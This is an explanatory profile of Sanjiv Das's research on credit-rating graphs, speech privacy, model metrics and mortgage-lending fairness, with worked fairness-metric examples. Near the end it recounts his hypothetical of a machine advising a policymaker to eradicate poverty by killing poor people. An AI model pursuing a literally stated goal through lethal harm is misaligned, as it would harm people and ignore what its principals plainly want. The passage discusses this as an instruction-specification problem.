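In 2023 Das and four co-authors used the text of SEC filings to build a graph for credit rating, a network in which related companies are linked. A model that uses the graph can draw on information about linked companies as well as each company's own figures, and this improved on ratings from the figures alone. Das had also used links between banks in his systemic risk score, but he chose that formula himself, whereas the credit-rating model learns from data how much the links matter.

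He has also worked on privacy in speech. Software that detects emotion in a recording usually turns the sound into an embedding, a list of numbers describing its features, which can also be used to identify the speaker. In a 2023 paper, Das and three co-authors shuffled the embeddings, which made speakers harder to identify but still allowed a program to detect their emotions. A company could then, in principle, study how callers feel without keeping data that identifies them by voice.

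His work on comparing language models came a year later. *PPLqa* (2024) proposes an unsupervised metric for the quality of generative models, which means that people don't first have to label examples of good and bad answers. Such a metric would make comparing models much cheaper, since having people grade long answers is slow and expensive.

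## What has he concluded about bias in lending and the wider risks of AI?

Das's main finding on lending is that American mortgage lenders treated most applicants fairly between 2009 and 2015. He published it in 2023 with Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, two finance professors at Berkeley. Stanton and Wallace had earlier estimated that discrimination caused about a million rejections in the same years. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, but doing so requires deciding what to measure, a question Das addressed in a 2021 paper.

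### Choosing a metric

*Fairness Measures for Machine Learning in Finance* grew out of Das's work at Amazon, and eight of his nine co-authors also worked on the Clarify paper. In his list of publications, Das describes the finance paper as a pipeline that measures both fairness and accuracy. Data scientists broadly agree on how to measure accuracy, but Das and his co-authors argued that finance has no agreed metric for fairness, so they looked at which metrics are useful before a model is trained and which are useful afterwards.

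Before training, the first thing to check is who is in the data. Hardt and colleagues define class imbalance as

CI = (nₐ − n_d) / n

where nₐ and n_d are the numbers of people in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups and n is the total. It is 0 when the groups are the same size and close to 1 when the disadvantaged group is almost absent. The next checks are whether past outcomes differ between the groups and whether something like the type of loan accounts for the gap, which is the job of CDD.

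After training, one can also compare the model's mistakes across groups. Suppose a lender's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and more applicants in group A than in group B would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved | 80 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Share of good borrowers approved (recall) | 90% | 90% |
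| Share of approved borrowers who repay (precision) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of bad borrowers approved | 40% | 10% |
| Decisions that are correct (accuracy) | 84% | 90% |

This model is fair by recall and precision, which are equal for both groups, but its approval rate is 30 percentage points higher for group A. It is more accurate for group B, yet applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan if they are in group A. If the lender raised group B's approvals to 80, at most 50 of those borrowers would repay, so precision for group B could not exceed 62.5%.

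France's supervisor of banks and insurers, ACPR (2026), also says in a discussion paper that no lender can meet every fairness requirement at once when risk differs between groups. It wants lenders to be explicit about how they balance fairness, performance and inclusion. So there was still no agreed fairness metric five years after Das's paper, and there may never be one, because the choice depends partly on which mistakes people think are worse.

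The 2021 paper also covers simple ways to reduce bias. ACPR sorts such corrections by when they happen. A lender can alter the data before training, as Das's students did when they relabelled borderline cases. It can change what the model optimizes during training, or adjust decisions afterwards, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. American lenders could hardly use separate cutoffs for race, since that would openly treat applicants differently because of it.

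The supervisor also recommends confidence intervals for fairness metrics. If a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another, the gap is 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 23. Because the interval includes zero, a lender that adjusted its decisions to close the gap might be correcting a difference that arose by chance.

### Were mortgage lenders fair?

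In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Das, Stanton and Wallace reviewed the research on bias in credit scoring and applied several fairness metrics to Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) data on mortgage applications. They found that women and especially minorities were underrepresented in the data, which can make a model's predictions worse for them.

*Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a later working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025), counted 160.2 million applications from white people and 19.1 million from black people between 2004 and 2023. That is a class imbalance of 0.79. A model trained to minimize errors across those two groups would learn mainly from white applicants. If the signs of a good borrower differed between the groups, the model could misjudge black applicants and still score well overall. The risk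 is greater for a small lender with a few hundred minority applicants than for someone with the national data.

Das and his colleagues tested for group fairness and for individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike. Lenders mostly did well on both. But they turned down some women while lending to similar men nearby, and turned down some minority applicants while lending to similar white neighbors. Das and his co-authors said this needed further study.

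They were right not to claim more. If lenders approve 80% of applicants with a certain income and loan size, regardless of sex, and a rejected woman has five close male matches, the chance that at least one of them got a loan is over 99.9%. To show bias, they would have to find that rejected women have approved male matches more often than rejected men have approved female matches.

Das's students lacked applicants' credit scores, and that is a problem here too. Elzayn and colleagues point out that HMDA records include credit scores only from 2018, so anyone studying earlier years has to add them from another source.

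### A million rejections

Stanton and Wallace had already studied the same market with Bartlett and Morse. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), the four economists estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 0.74 million and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015.

They started from the law, under which only creditworthiness can justify treating minority borrowers worse. Creditworthiness is hard to observe, but much of the American mortgage market has a price for it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which Congress created to support mortgage lending, take on the risk of default and charge for it according to a published schedule. A lender that pays this charge has largely passed on the risk. If the lender still charges a black borrower more than an otherwise equivalent white one, credit risk is not a good explanation for the difference.

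Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan to buy a home, the difference is about $237 a year. In total, these borrowers paid $765 million a year in extra interest.

They also looked at fintech lenders, which rely on algorithms more than on loan officers. These lenders discriminated in prices but not in approvals. One explanation the economists offer is that the algorithms charge more where there is less competition. An algorithm could do that without any data on race, so replacing loan officers with algorithms may remove bias in approvals but not in prices.

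Lenders could have been mostly fair and still have wrongly rejected a million people, partly because the market is so large. The Philadelphia sample contains 38.8 million applications from black and Hispanic people over twenty years, or about 13.6 million in an average seven-year period. On that rough basis, discrimination would have affected between 5% and 10% of minority applications.

The problem looks much worse as a share of rejections. If lenders turned down a quarter of those 13.6 million applications, discrimination would account for between a fifth and two-fifths of the rejections. A metric based on approvals can make the same market look fairer than one based on rejections. If lenders approve 90% of one group and 80% of another, the second group's approval rate is 89% of the first's, but its rejection rate is twice as high.

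Missing credit scores probably don't explain why the 2023 paper's findings are more favorable to lenders. White applicants have higher scores on average, so leaving the scores out would normally make lenders look more biased than they were.

A more likely problem is that HMDA data don't show whether borrowers repaid their loans. Anyone who calculates recall from these data alone has to treat the lender's decision as the correct answer, so a model that copied every unfair rejection would have perfect recall for both groups.

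The pricing result is the strongest evidence of discrimination here, because there is an outside benchmark for what lenders should charge for credit risk. The estimate of rejections is less certain, because lenders turn people down for reasons that are hard to see in data, such as income the applicant can't document. Even if lenders act "mostly fairly", there could still be a lot of discrimination in a market this large, so the 2023 paper doesn't clear them.

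### Six definitions of fairness

Elzayn and colleagues compared several definitions. They matched HMDA applications to repayment records, which gave them about 39.3 million loans, and counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. They had access to a confidential version of the HMDA data that is more detailed than the public one.

| Definition | What it compares between groups |
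|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rates |
| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates after allowing for applicants' recorded characteristics |
| Equalized odds | Denial rates among creditworthy applicants |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among borrowers |
| Marginal outcome test | Lending standards |
| Representativeness | How underrepresented each group is among approved applicants |

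Statistical parity and predictive parity led to different conclusions. Lenders rejected black applicants much more often than white ones, so by statistical parity the market was unfair to black applicants. But 8.3% of black borrowers in the matched data defaulted, compared with 2.3% of white borrowers. By predictive parity, that suggests lenders were too lenient with black applicants, since they accepted more risk from them.

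Both comparisons can mislead. Suppose a lender approves any applicant with less than a 10% risk of default, regardless of race. Of its 100 white borrowers, 90 have a 1% risk and 10 have a 9% risk. Of its 100 black borrowers, 50 have a 1% risk and 50 have a 9% risk. The average default rate is 1.8% for white borrowers and 5% for black borrowers, even though the lender used the same standard for both groups. The marginal outcome test avoids this problem by comparing the borrowers who only just qualified, who have a 9% risk in either group.

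Equalized odds poses a different problem, because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The economists used machine learning to identify people who had applied to more than one lender, and based two of their six measures on these applicants. They are useful because someone rejected by one lender may get a loan from another, which creates a repayment record.

The Philadelphia study can't settle the disagreement between the two earlier papers. It doesn't cover prices, where the evidence of discrimination was clearest, or individual fairness, so it doesn't test what Das found about neighbors. Its data also start only when someone applies. The economists cite evidence that minority applicants may get less help with their applications, and that some may be discouraged from applying at all. A lender that discouraged weaker minority candidates from applying could look fairer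 in these data.

### Explaining a rejection

Das and colleagues also found that modern machine learning substantially outperforms logistic regression, the industry's standard method. With HMDA data, that most likely means it better predicts lenders' decisions. A bank would care more about predicting who repays, where the gain could be larger or smaller.

The drawback they identify is that machine learning is much harder to explain to rejected applicants, regulators or courts. Logistic regression calculates the probability p of a good outcome from

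log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or debt, and each β is a fixed weight. A lender can compare the terms and tell an applicant that their debts counted against them most. In a more complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income, the size of the loan and dozens of other things, so no single weight describes it.

Lenders can use Shapley values to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, but another of Das's papers gives a reason for caution. In 2021 he, Bilal Zafar and four other co-authors tested whether explanations of neural text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, are stable. A typical explanation ranks the words that most influenced the result. The researchers compared models that were identical except for the random numbers they started training from, and also compared trained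 models with models whose parameters were random. The explanations were less similar than expected in the first comparison and less different than expected in the second.

If credit models behave the same way, two equally accurate ones could reject the same applicant but produce different explanations. The applicant might then pay off a debt that had affected only one model's decision. The study was about text, though, and a model that uses twenty numbers from an application form may well be more stable.

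### What Das has said in public

At an event on the ethics of AI at Santa Clara, Das described three problems with bias in machine learning. The first, as quoted on the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics website, is that "you are what you eat," meaning that a machine trained on biased police data will learn the bias.

The second problem is that biased decisions produce more biased data. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police send 60% of their patrols to one of them. About 60% of recorded crimes will then come from that district. If a program allocates the next patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stays at 60–40 indefinitely, and the records seem to justify it. If it sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the other district soon appears to have none. Similarly, a bank that rejects good borrowers never sees them repay, so it never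 finds out that it was wrong.

The third problem Das raises is that a machine may do something its creator can't explain and would never have considered. He imagined a policymaker who gives a machine a lot of global data and asks how to eradicate poverty. The machine's answer is to kill all the poor people.

This is a problem of instructions more than of bias. If the goal is to reduce the number of poor people to zero, killing them achieves it. The policymaker left out something too obvious to say. A present-day language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and would be very unlikely to suggest this. But people still give computers goals that leave out part of what they want, and less shocking mistakes are harder to notice. Das offered the story as a hypothetical about a machine giving advice, and reading it as a forecast of catastrophe would be a stretch.

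He was more optimistic in an essay on human prejudice for Zócalo Public Square, written with Bhagwan Chowdhry and Barney Hartman-Glaser of UCLA. According to MetroMBA's *Leavey School Professor on the Social Implications of Big Data*, they argued that people are hardwired to make snap judgments, such as whether a dark shape on the ground is a snake or a rope, because survival once depended on them. The same habit leads people to judge strangers by race, gender, age or build, sometimes with terrible results.

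Jumping away from a rope does almost no harm, while ignoring a snake can be fatal, so it makes sense to jump even if most things that look like snakes are ropes. But when people mistake a stranger for a threat, their false alarm harms the stranger.

In the essay, Das and his two co-authors proposed more data as the remedy. They argued that if people could quickly process a lot of information about a situation, they would use all of it and rely less on appearance. They imagined tools such as phone scanners and wearable motion sensors, but warned that the technology needed major advances before anyone could use it responsibly.

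This is hard to reconcile with "you are what you eat". Whether big data reduces prejudice depends on which data one adds. Knowing more about a particular stranger, such as whether he is carrying a weapon, should make his race less relevant. But more records of past arrests won't help if the police made those arrests unfairly, and could make a biased prediction look better supported.

As keynote speaker at Fordham University's first fintech conference, Das also predicted that AI would handle at least 5% of economic transactions in the near future, according to a summary by Santa Clara University. It is hard to tell whether he was right because "handle" is vague. The 5% figure was very low if handling includes checking card payments for fraud, but reaching 5% would be an enormous change if it means that a program decides what to buy and pays for it.

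In the same talk, he said banks were asking how to make money from the data they already had, and that any bank that didn't become a technology company was probably at risk.
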